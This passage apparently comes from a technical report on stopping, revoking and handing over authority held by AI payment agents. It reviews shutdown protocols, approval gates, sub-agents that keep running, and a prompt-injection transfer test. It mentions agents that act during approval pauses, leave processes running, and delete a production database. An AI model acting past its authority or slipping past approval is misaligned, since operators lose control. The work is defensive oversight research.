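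| 11:06 | The program assumes that the order failed and sends it again |

The program that empties the queue never receives Q's token, and its own key is valid, so nothing stops the first payment. If the second order has a new reference number, the bank pays twice. The company could prevent both payments by storing the grant number with each order and having the program look up G3 just before it contacts the bank. Once the program has contacted the bank, the company needs the bank's help to stop the money.

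A queue is only one place where authority can survive. Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise it:

| What Q leaves behind | How it acts later | How the company can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | Another program carries it out | Check the grant as the message leaves the queue |
| Scheduled job | A timer starts it at three o'clock | Delete the schedule and check the grant when any job starts |
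| Reservation | The bank has set aside $6,000 and completes the payment at noon | Cancel the reservation at the bank |
| Retry | A program repeats a request that seemed to fail | Keep one reference number per payment and check the grant before each attempt |
| Sub-agent | It carries on with its own token | Revoke the token and end the process |

Stopping an agent can start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that launches a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. M's company might have set up a backup payment agent to take over whenever Q stops sending such a signal. The operator would then have to disable the backup before stopping Q.

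Lu's procedure for shutting down AI systems during testing would also suit the invoice run. A controller records everything each agent starts or delegates, in a place the agents cannot alter. At shutdown, it uses the record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions that could restart the work, such as a note in shared memory that the next agent should finish Q's payments. A separate verifier then checks for anything still running. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping Q's.

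### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Suppose Q has started a helper, H, to pay the smaller invoices. If the operator ends Q's process and does nothing else, H keeps paying them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends recursive shutdown, in which a supervisor that receives a stop signal passes it to its sub-agents. It also recommends limiting how long every agent can run, so that an orphaned agent like H eventually stops by itself, and capping the number of sub-agents and the resources they can use.

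Recursive shutdown fails if a supervisor crashes before it can pass the stop signal to its children. *Supervision Without Blocking* (2026), a design for software that runs many cooperating processes, avoids this problem. When a supervisor dies, the surrounding software drops its record of the supervisor's children, which automatically sends each child a stop signal. The children finish their current turn and shut down, which stops their own children in the same way. A background task forcibly ends any child that has not exited within a fixed grace period.

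*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that the coding agents Claude and Gemini leave background processes behind, while Codex removes them. The timing of the stop can also matter, according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026). (A harness is the program that runs a model and carries out its tool calls.) If someone kills a run just after it has locked a resource, but before it is ready to handle a stop signal, its command can keep running and the lock can remain, which may prevent other programs from using the resource.

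These methods rely on records of which agent started which, and these may differ from the records of which agent authorised which. Like a cascading revocation, a stop signal from Q would also end V's work for the legal department. The company should therefore use its delegation graph to decide which agents to stop, and use the process records only to find what those agents have left running.

### What operators expect from pause, reject, cancel and timeout

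Most developers don't write these controls themselves. They use an agent framework, a software kit that runs the agent's steps and comes with functions for pausing and cancelling. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks against what the names of these functions and the documentation lead an operator to expect:

| Control | What an operator expects | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
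| Pause for approval | The run has no outside effects until a person decides | In all five frameworks with an approval gate, a parallel action went ahead during the pause |
| Reject | A rejected action never happens | The parallel action had already happened |
| Resume | The agent doesn't repeat completed work | Two frameworks repeated an action; three did not |
| Cancel | Nothing more happens once the system confirms the cancellation | In all six, some kinds of tool still completed their action |
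| Timeout | Nothing more happens after the deadline | In three, the action happened after the system had reported a timeout |

The five frameworks with an approval gate were LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, has no gate because it asks for a person's opinion only after a tool has run. Khan describes the results as a mismatch with expectations and leaves it to each framework's maintainers to say whether the behaviour is a fault.

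The approval problem arises because frameworks run several branches of a task at the same time. Suppose one branch of Q's workflow requests the clerk's approval for a supplier while another sends the payment. The pause for approval suspends only the first branch. The payment goes out in the same step, before the clerk can answer, so even an instant rejection would come too late. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

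Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out when this happens. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request, on a parallel branch, went ahead during the pause, while none of the 694 actions in a later step did. A company using LangGraph can therefore avoid the problem by putting the payment in a later step than the approval, as long as the developer, not the model, decides the order.

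The timeout results show that better behaviour is possible. The OpenAI kit does not attach its built-in timeout to a tool it cannot interrupt. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the action has finished, so the report is accurate but the operator has to wait past the deadline.

### How often models trigger the problem

These first tests used fixed programs, so they show what the frameworks allow but not what models do. Khan then ran four models on three tasks that earlier trials had shown were likely to cause parallel actions. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the action took effect during the pause:

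| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

The framework carried out the sensitive action every time a model requested it alongside a harmless one, so the differences between models reflect how often each model made such a request.

On tasks that Khan had not designed for this purpose, the models usually looked things up in parallel but made changes one at a time. In 431 turns of a customer-service benchmark, they never requested a sensitive action together with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more sensitive actions in 9 of 52 batches, while Claude never did. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent changes to make, such as releasing software and announcing it, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Paying a supplier and telling them about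 it is a similar job, so M's company can't rely on Q to act one step at a time.

There is less evidence from real use. Khan found 13 public reports of related faults, mostly about repeated work or approval requests that the framework mishandled. No user in these reports described an action going through while they were deciding, although a user might never notice. Newer models may make parallel requests more or less often than these four, but a framework with this weakness will carry out whatever they request.

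### A gate in front of every effect

Khan's repair leaves the frameworks as they are and adds a separate program, SoundGate, between the agent's tools and the outside world. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate the number of the run and a fixed key for the action, such as "pay invoice 118". The gate then applies four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- It keeps refusing an action that someone has rejected.
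- It releases each action only once, so a repeated step can't pay twice.
- After a cancellation, it refuses every later action from that run.

When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action took effect during a pause. In 20 customer-service conversations, the gate approved all 20 legitimate changes and added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The conversations typically took more than half a minute.

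The gate prevents double payment only if every retry uses the same key. If a retry is keyed as "payment attempt 2", the gate treats it as a new action and releases it. Using the invoice number as the key avoids this, because it stays the same however often the agent tries.

The gate also works only if there is no other route to the outside world. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, calls to that tool go unchecked. Khan's stronger version uses the operating system to block every network connection except the one to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails visibly the first time someone uses it. Shared files and memory need separate restrictions.

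For the same reason, the gate has to be in the right place. If M's company put it between Q and the payment queue, the gate would release the $4,000 order at 10:58 and could not recall it. If the company put it between the queue and the bank, the gate would block the order at 11:04, provided the operator had cancelled Q's run in the gate as well as revoking G3. Once the order has gone to the bank, the gate can't stop it in either position.

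### Establishing that a whole grant has stopped

M may want to withdraw the entire grant and know that nothing can still happen under it at the queue, the bank or any other service. Zhu and Wang call this state root-scoped quiescence. Their protocol establishes it in four steps, followed by a verdict:

1. **Retire the current grant period.** The authorization server numbers the periods of M's authority, and the present one is period 1. It permanently records that period 1 is over, so nobody can delegate or extend authority under it. It also fixes the list of services and messages that the shutdown has to cover.
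2. **Block the old period at every service.** Each service installs its own block. If the bank's block starts at 11:00:20, the bank refuses any later order under period 1. A payment that it accepted at 11:00:10 still stands, and the bank must issue a receipt for it.
3. **Account for messages in transit.** The queue may truthfully report that it is empty, and the bank that it has received nothing, while an order is travelling between them. The protocol therefore gives each message a unique number. It requires one record that the message left and one that the recipient accepted it, a block refused it or it expired. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.
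4. **Move shared work to an independent grant.** Suppose V is reading a contract that M's grant and L's grant each allow it to read. V may continue once the system has moved the task, unchanged, to L's current grant.

This shutdown covers everything that depends on M's grant period, including R's reading. To stop only the payments, the company could register the power to pay as a separate root with its own periods.

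The protocol then gives one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Stopped | Every listed service has blocked the old period, and the records account for all the work and messages under it |
| Not stopped | There is proof of a live task, a message in transit or an effect after a block |
| Cannot tell | Some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory |

A lack of news never turns "cannot tell" into "stopped", however long the company waits.

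Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, and all ended as expected. The most informative cases used a worker program that already had an action scheduled when the shutdown began:

| What the controller did | Cases | Did the late action take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received a confirmation | 2 | Yes |
| Retired the grant period but installed no block | 1 | Yes |
| Retired the period and installed a block | 2 | No |
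| Did the same, then restarted or faced a program with outdated records | 2 | No |

The comparison shows that the block at the service stopped the action, since neither the confirmed cancellation nor the retired period was enough without it. The remaining cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and attempts to reuse a certificate. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified. But the whole test ran locally with dummy actions, so it supports the protocol's logic without showing whether real banks and cloud services can supply the evidence the protocol needs.

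Zhu and Wang also prove that some services can never receive a "stopped" verdict. Suppose a bank won't list its pending orders and has no way to block an old grant. M's company would see the same thing whether or not the bank was holding one of Q's orders. A "stopped" verdict would be wrong if it was, so the only sound verdict is "cannot tell". Liu and colleagues used the same kind of argument to show that confirmation of delivery doesn't prove enforcement.

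The company can avoid this position by choosing its services carefully. If the bank enforces an expiry time on every order, an order that expires at 11:15 can't lead to a payment at noon. Without an expiry time, a block or a reliable status report, the company should keep counting the $4,000 as spent until it learns otherwise.

### Stopping is not undoing

Even when a grant has stopped completely, a thief may already have received $4,000. Zhu and Wang's certificate accounts for payments that the bank accepted before its block, but does not recover them. To recover them, the company needs compensation, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund. Compensation rarely restores the original state, because the bank may charge a fee, the supplier may already have shipped the goods, and nobody can unsend an email.

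Researchers disagree about whether compensation needs its own permission. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a policy that allows an action on some condition also allows its reversal if the condition later fails. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as separate work that someone must authorise. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) lists invalid compensation, unauthorised effects and duplicate effects among the safety violations that a recovery must avoid.

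Automatic permission to reverse an action is reasonable if the reversal can only restore what was there before. Cancelling an order that the bank hasn't yet carried out leaves the money in M's account, so the company could allow it in advance. A refund involves new decisions about how much to ask for and which account should receive the money. If a thief misled Q with an invoice, the thief could also supply the account for the "refund". A refund should therefore require separate authorization if someone has to choose its amount or destination, if it costs extra, or if other people's work already depends on the payment.

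Q shouldn't carry out the refund, because it no longer has authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. At M's company that would include the operator, but the operator has no right to move money. M could solve this at nine o'clock by authorising the clerk to recall any payment Q makes and return the money only to the account it came from.

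*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes. None of them measured how well a system reverses an agent's outside effects after the agent's authority has lapsed.

Delaying a payment can make a refund unnecessary. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) collects an agent's outside actions during a task, checks them together and only then releases them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also holds back irreversible actions until it has settled the work they belong to. If it abandons the work, it discards the unreleased actions and tries to reverse the released ones where possible.

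If Q's payments waited in a batch until noon, a revocation at eleven could delete them. But suppliers would wait longer for their money, and a fraud that nobody noticed before noon would still succeed. The method also depends on correct labels. Mohammadi and colleagues report that their system held back irreversible actions when it had classified them correctly, so a payment mislabelled as reversible could still be sent early.

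### When half done is worse than finished

Some work is dangerous to interrupt. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares stopping an AI agent to shutting down a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion the operators wanted to prevent. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it.

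Suppose a company has an agent replace the key that four payment gateways use to sign in to the bank. The agent deletes the old key, creates a new one and installs it at each gateway in turn. If someone stops the agent after the first step, the company can't pay anybody. Khan's gate would not prevent this, because after a cancellation it blocks every action, including the steps that would finish the job.

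Changing the order of the steps removes most of the danger. If the agent creates the new key, installs it at all four gateways and deletes the old key last, the operator can stop the agent at any point without interrupting payments. The old key may stay valid for longer than planned, which is a smaller problem unless someone has stolen it.

Not every operation has a safe order. A trading agent that replaces one investment with another has to sell before it can buy, and in between the company may lose money if prices move. Suppose stopping halfway would cost $5,000 on average, while finishing the trade would cost $20,000 if the agent is compromised and nothing if it isn't. If p is the probability that the agent is compromised, finishing is the better choice when

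p × $20,000 < $5,000

or when p is below 25 per cent. The threshold for suspending Q was only 0.625 per cent, so an alarm that justifies holding a payment may be too weak to justify abandoning a trade in the middle.

Even when work should be finished, the suspect agent doesn't have to finish it. An ordinary program could complete the trade under a short-lived grant that covers only the remaining purchase, at a price within set limits. Lu likewise recommends that if a service must keep running, a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. The company has to decide in advance which operations qualify. It also has to read their progress from the gateway's records rather than rely on the agent's own account, because a compromised agent could always claim to be halfway through something important.

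The replacement also needs to know exactly where the work stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends telling the model whether an interrupted action "did not run" or "did not finish". Q's replacement can safely send a payment that did not run, but one that did not finish may have gone through, so the replacement must check with the bank first.

The law gives little guidance on these choices. As Perez points out, the EU's AI Act doesn't define the "safe state" in which high-risk systems must be able to halt. In a survey of 40 legal and policy documents on AI from several countries, Perez found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when work may resume.

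## Handing the task to a human or another agent

The suppliers still expect payment after Q stops. Suppose Q paid $18,000 before eleven o'clock, and the bank hasn't confirmed a further order for $4,000. Twelve ordinary invoices worth $9,000 remain, and three other payments are on hold because the suppliers' bank details changed. Under the company's division of powers, M, P or the clerk can order a handover. The work could go to the clerk or to a second payment agent, S.

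### The steps of a handover

1. **Freeze the task.** The gateway refuses every new payment for these invoices, whoever sends it, and keeps the existing holds.
2. **Choose the recipient.** The company picks a person or agent that can do the work and doesn't share the fault that stopped Q.
3. **Pass on the state.** The recipient gets a record of what is finished, what is uncertain, what remains and what Q promised to others.
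4. **Issue fresh authority.** The authorization server creates a new grant, G4, that covers only the remaining work, and leaves it inactive.
5. **Confirm acceptance.** The recipient confirms that it has the record and will do the work.
6. **Resume.** The server activates G4, and the gateway lifts the freeze for the new holder only.

If S could pay before it had the record, it might repeat the $4,000 order. Acceptance needs its own step because a message may go unread. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) points out that an agent that passes a decision to someone by email may not know whether that person has seen it. If the clerk doesn't accept in time, the server should cancel G4 and the company should choose somebody else. Otherwise everyone may assume that the clerk is paying the suppliers.

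The record could look like this:

| Item | In the invoice run | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work | Payments totalling $18,000 | The bank |
| Uncertain work | One $4,000 order and its reference number | The gateway; the bank must say what happened |
| Remaining work | Twelve invoices worth $9,000 | The invoice system |
| Holds | Payments to three suppliers | The gateway |
| Promises | Q told one supplier to expect payment by three o'clock | Q's sent messages |
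| Earlier actions | The history that the gateway checks for forbidden combinations | The gateway |
| Reason for the handover | A malicious invoice asked for payment to a new account | The clerk's notes |

The table omits Q's own summary of the morning because whatever misled Q may also have shaped the summary. Anthropic takes a similar precaution in Claude Code, where the classifier that reviews the agent's actions isn't given the agent's explanations, since they might lead it to allow something dangerous. The classifier also checks work when one agent delegates it to another, and again when the results come back, because something the helper read during the task may have compromised it. If the second check finds a problem, the results are still returned, but with a warning. For payments, the company should keep the task frozen instead.

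The record should include the reason for the handover because a replacement does better when it can see what went wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents that took over failed computer tasks at different depths. One agent, trained on examples of recovery, repaired other agents' failures better than those agents did themselves, as long as the root cause was still in the text it could read. Later takeovers were harder. When agents resumed their own failed work, all four that could still finish some tasks at depth 20 finished fewer at depth 25. At several points they noticed the error more often but completed the task less often, so S's ability to describe Q's mistake doesn't prove that S can finish the payments.

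### Why the old token should stay behind

S should receive the invoices with its own grant, G4, even though sending Q's token would be quicker. The operator has revoked that token, and restoring it would also put Q back to work. The token also permits far more than S needs, since it let Q spend up to $50,000, check suppliers and delegate once more. G4 can limit S to $9,000 and to suppliers whose details haven't changed, and prevent it from delegating further. G4 should name P's grant as its parent so that the company can later remove S alone.

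A replacement agent should not inherit the permissions the first agent collected, because it would then start with the broadest permissions the first agent ever had. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products and found that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals keep widening what an agent may do, with no principled way to narrow it again. They link the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to settings that let the agent write to production during a development task.

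An approval given to Q can also look like an approval for S. When Anthropic's classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. So the clerk's approval of one payment by Q at ten o'clock should not count as permission for S to make a similar one at noon.

### Two holders at once

Suppose the server activates S at 11:10, but one payment gateway still accepts Q for another five seconds. Both agents may pay the same invoice. A single gateway that releases payment for each invoice number only once would prevent the duplicate, but two gateways would need a shared record to do so.

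*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how to replace an agent without this overlap. The paper covers agents that edit their own code and produce new versions of themselves, but a company that swaps one payment agent for another has the same problem. A ledger outside the agents' control records what each version may do, and every action must pass a checkpoint that consults the ledger.

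Replacing an agent takes two steps. First, the ledger reserves the old agent's exact remaining allowance for its successor, and from then on it rejects new actions from the old agent. Then a single transaction disables the old agent and activates the new one, so the two can never act at the same time.

To test whether a crash could leave a handover half-finished, Zhu and Wang killed the program at 16 points while it was saving the handover to disk. After 12 of the interruptions, the program recovered the complete state from before the handover, and after the other four it recovered the complete state from after it. It never left both agents active or both inactive. The test used one ledger stored in files, so it doesn't show that several servers would agree after a network failure.

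This kind of replacement suits a planned upgrade but not Q, because under Zhu and Wang's rules, revoking an agent also removes the authority of every successor descended from it. If a successor was offline at the time, its next request fails. S therefore has to receive its authority from P or M, not Q.

### Copies and earlier versions

Zhu and Wang's main concern is that copying an agent can multiply its budget, as when P gives each of two payment agents the full $50,000. Their ledger applies the limit to the whole group:

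amount already spent + remaining allowances of all active agents ≤ original grant

M granted $50,000. Q spent $18,000, and the company must count the uncertain $4,000 as spent, which leaves $28,000. If the company makes two copies of a payment agent, it can split the $28,000 between them, either equally or as $20,000 and $8,000, for example, but it cannot give each copy the full amount.

Zhu and Wang's rules also require a single grant to cover the whole action, so two copies can't combine permissions that are harmful together, such as reading confidential files and sending messages outside the company.

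A rollback, which restores an earlier version of an agent, can also restore its old authority. If the company reinstalls the version of Q it saved at nine o'clock, that version's own records will show the full $50,000 as unspent. The ledger treats the restored version as a new agent with a new number, which needs fresh approval and gets none of the spent money back. In one test, an agent had used 90 of 100 units, and its successor could use only the remaining 10.

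This protection does not carry over when a new root grant replaces the old one, because the new grant starts its own count of spending. A separate ceiling still applies to the whole group, but it limits only what active agents hold at one moment and does not count what they spent under earlier grants. If M cancelled the first grant and issued another for $50,000, the day's payments could reach $72,000. To keep the total within $50,000, M has to write the new grant for $28,000.

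Zhu and Wang tested their rules against simpler ones on 32 cases, and theirs gave the intended answer every time. One simpler rule, which checks each successor against its parent's limit, gave the intended answer in 29 cases but missed the copying of one budget into two. A company could therefore test that rule quite thoroughly and never find the fault. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the simpler rules. They also repeated the 32 decisions around two public programs, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying agent, and got the same answers.

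### Choosing an agent without the same fault

The right replacement depends on why Q failed:

| What went wrong | Poor choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious invoice misled Q | Any agent that will read the same invoice | An ordinary program that takes account numbers from a trusted directory |
| An update made Q's model careless | Another agent on the updated model | The previous version, or a different model |
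| Somebody stole Q's key | A copy of Q with the same key | The same model with a new key |
| Q's grant was too broad | Any agent under the same grant | Any competent agent, once P has narrowed the grant |
| The bank's service is down | Any agent | Nobody, until the service returns |

If the company doesn't yet know the cause, it should choose a recipient that differs from Q in several ways at once. Buying the replacement from another developer may not be enough, because an attack built for one company's model can work better on a competitor's model than on that company's newer ones. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, testers tuned hidden instructions to mislead Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, then tried them on other models. With no additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09 per cent of the time on average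 against Anthropic's newer models. Keeping the malicious invoice away from S is therefore safer than relying on S to ignore it.

### When a person takes over

The clerk doesn't have Q's technical faults, but hasn't been doing Q's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation weakens the abilities a supervisor needs. One is situation awareness, or knowing what is happening and what it implies. It declines when people go from doing a job to watching it. Supervisors also show automation bias, accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and their own skills fade from lack of practice. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less ready to handle a system's failures as the system does more by itself.

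Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills. At M's company, the clerk could pay a few invoices by hand every week to keep those skills. The paper reviews other people's research and doesn't test these remedies on people supervising agents.

Even a person who checks the work may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents' work, some of which had hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The handover record should therefore state which check is needed. If a supplier's bank account has changed, the clerk has to phone the supplier on a number the company already had, and the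 gateway shouldn't release the payment until the clerk has recorded the call.

The clerk also needs to be able to change the action S proposes, not just approve it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service separates "user confirmation", in which a person approves a proposed action, from "return of control", in which the person can change its details first. With user confirmation alone, S would still choose the account and the amount, which the clerk should decide in a real handover.

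There is little evidence on how long a person needs to take over from an AI agent. Scerri and colleagues report how long users took to respond to an earlier generation of software assistants. Users took about five minutes to answer a question on a workstation and about an hour on a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether to give a talk. These times are for answering a single question, so a clerk taking over a half-finished payment run would need extra time to understand it.

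### What people approve

Approval requests are the most common way of returning decisions to people, and 15 of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues reviewed use them. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to run a command or make a change, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

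The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's usage data from early 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose above 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 to 9 per cent of work steps, which suggests that experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see a problem. Many interruptions had little to do with danger, since about a third supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

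Other evidence suggests why people stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its staff who used its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command beginning with "python", which can start almost any program. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports similar habits among software practitioners who were interviewed or surveyed, and warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

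Setting rules in advance might spare users the fatigue of approving each action. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

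| Who decided | Share of excessive actions blocked | Requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model, then the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The person's standing rules, then the person | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The group with standing rules did worst because its members rarely decided in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. Some approvals may have been sensible, since nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment ended. Even so, an "ask" rule postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be busy.

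Given these results, M should plan for a handover by settling as many cases as possible at nine o'clock with "allow" or "never". For the rest, the clerk should receive one plan, such as twelve payments to known accounts for $9,000 in total, with any unusual payment shown separately. If the twelve payments came as separate requests, the clerk would be more likely to approve each one quickly.

### How long to wait for an answer

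An agent that asks a person for a decision needs to know what to do if no answer comes. Scerri and colleagues call the agent's plan a transfer-of-control strategy. They write H(5)A for a strategy in which the agent asks a human, waits up to five minutes and then decides by itself. A longer strategy can ask several people in turn, and can include an action that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing a meeting.

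Scerri and colleagues developed the idea after simpler rules failed. Their research group used agents, each called Friday, to rearrange meetings and order lunch. At first, a Friday that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people waited in the meeting room. The researchers then had each Friday act alone if its user didn't answer within five minutes. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

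The replacement system chose a strategy by weighing how good each party's decision was likely to be, how soon each would answer, how much harm the delay would do, and how much harm would come from getting more time to decide. The earlier failures didn't recur in more than six months of use. The best strategy passed control more than once in 70 per cent of randomly generated test problems.

**A worked example.** A supplier's driver won't unload until the company pays, but the supplier's bank details have changed, so S asks the clerk. Assume the following:

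- Each minute of waiting costs $2.
- The safe default is to pay nothing and have the goods delivered tomorrow, which costs $40.
- There is a 70 per cent chance that the clerk is at the desk and answers in 5 minutes on average, and a 30 per cent chance that the clerk is out and answers in 60 minutes on average.
- In either case, an answer is equally likely in each minute that passes, and the clerk always decides correctly.

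If the average answer takes m minutes and S waits at most T minutes before using the default, the expected cost is

2m + (40 − 2m) × e^(−T/m)

Waiting for as long as it takes costs $10 on average if the clerk is at the desk and $120 if the clerk is out. Since S doesn't know which is true, it has to weight the two cases by their chances:

expected cost = 43 + 21 × e^(−T/5) − 24 × e^(−T/60)

| What S does | Expected cost |
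|---|---|
| Uses the safe default at once | $40 |
| Waits 5 minutes, then uses it | $29 |
| Waits 13 minutes, then uses it | $25 |
| Waits 60 minutes, then uses it | $34 |
| Waits until the clerk answers | $43 |

Waiting indefinitely is worse than not asking at all, and the best time limit is about 13 minutes. After that much silence, the chance that the clerk is out has risen from 30 to 82 per cent. If S had the clerk's location, it wouldn't need a time limit, because it would wait if the clerk was at the desk and use the default at once if the clerk was out.

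Paying for more time may be better still. Suppose the driver will make another delivery first and come back in an hour for $10, and the delay has no other cost. If S uses the default when the clerk still hasn't answered by then, the expected cost falls to about $14.

The calculation works only if the default action is safe. Suppose S would instead pay the $6,000 bill when the time ran out, and there was a 5 per cent chance that the new account belonged to a thief. Acting alone would then cost $300 on average, which is more than the cost of waiting, even for a clerk who was out. The five-minute rule had this flaw because it returned the decision to an agent that was bad at making it.

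A default should be easy to undo and require no new permissions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent program that reserves a fare while it asks for approval, and releases the reservation if it can't reach anyone. Similarly, S could set the money aside at the bank without sending it.

### Letting an agent return

Once the clerk has dealt with the fraud, the company may want to give the task back to Q. Q needs a new grant because the company revoked the old one, and the return is another handover with the same six steps. Whatever the clerk paid counts against M's $50,000, and Q needs a record of which invoices are finished.

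Automatic rules for restoring authority don't suit a suspected fraud, so the company needs evidence that Q couldn't have produced by itself:

- Somebody has found the cause and removed it.
- In a test that moves no money, Q refuses the malicious invoice that misled it and several variations of it.
- The bank's records account for every payment that Q ordered.
- A person or system that Q doesn't control has checked the first three.

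Zhu and Wang build the last condition into their ledger. No agent can approve its own new version, and the certifier must be controlled by a different party from the one that proposed the change. Three approvals from agents controlled by the same party don't count as independent. Their prototype checks a fixed list of who controls whom, so a false entry would defeat the check.

If Q makes 50 trial payments without a mistake, the company can rule out only error rates above about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 per cent takes about 300 payments without a mistake. If the trial includes no malicious invoices, even 300 correct payments are little evidence of how Q will handle one.

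The first new grant of authority can cover a single action. When Codex's automatic reviewer refuses an action, a user can overrule it, but OpenAI limits the override to one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer also examines. M's company could let Q send one payment that the clerk has checked, then payments up to $1,000, and only later larger ones.

The company should also track the handback rate, which *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines as the share of human interventions after which the agent acts again. A high rate could mean that people fix problems quickly, or that they give control back too soon. The company can tell which by counting how often the clerk has to step in again soon after handing control back.

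### When the person is the weaker party

Authority sometimes should move from a person to an agent. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, people caught far fewer planted dangerous commands than the automatic check did. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands blocked only slightly, from 89.0 per cent with the check alone to 89.6 per cent.

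Records of real work suggest the same. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also sells the product. Despite these figures, it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

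In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. If the system had refused everything the model referred, it would have stopped all seven but also blocked three of the eleven actions the task required.

Wang and colleagues argue against letting models decide whether an action is safe. They say that only people know what they want, and that an attacker who can mislead one model may also be able to mislead the model that judges it. In April 2026 they found no product that relied on a model alone for this decision. Since August, Anthropic has made its automatic check the default for many users.

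The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because noticing a dangerous command is a different skill from knowing what the user wants. M's company could let an automatic check decide on routine payments within a plan that M has approved. The clerk would still make the decisions that depend on information no agent has, such as what a supplier says on the phone.

The automatic check that gains this authority must be separate from the agent requesting the payment. No agent should be able to take over approvals by reporting that the clerk is unreliable. Instead, M can set the condition for the transfer in advance and have the operator measure it. The operator occasionally inserts a harmless imitation of a fraudulent request and records whether the clerk refuses it. If the clerk refuses far fewer of these requests than the automatic check does, routine approvals pass to the check, and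 the clerk has more time for the telephone calls.

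## Recording who was responsible

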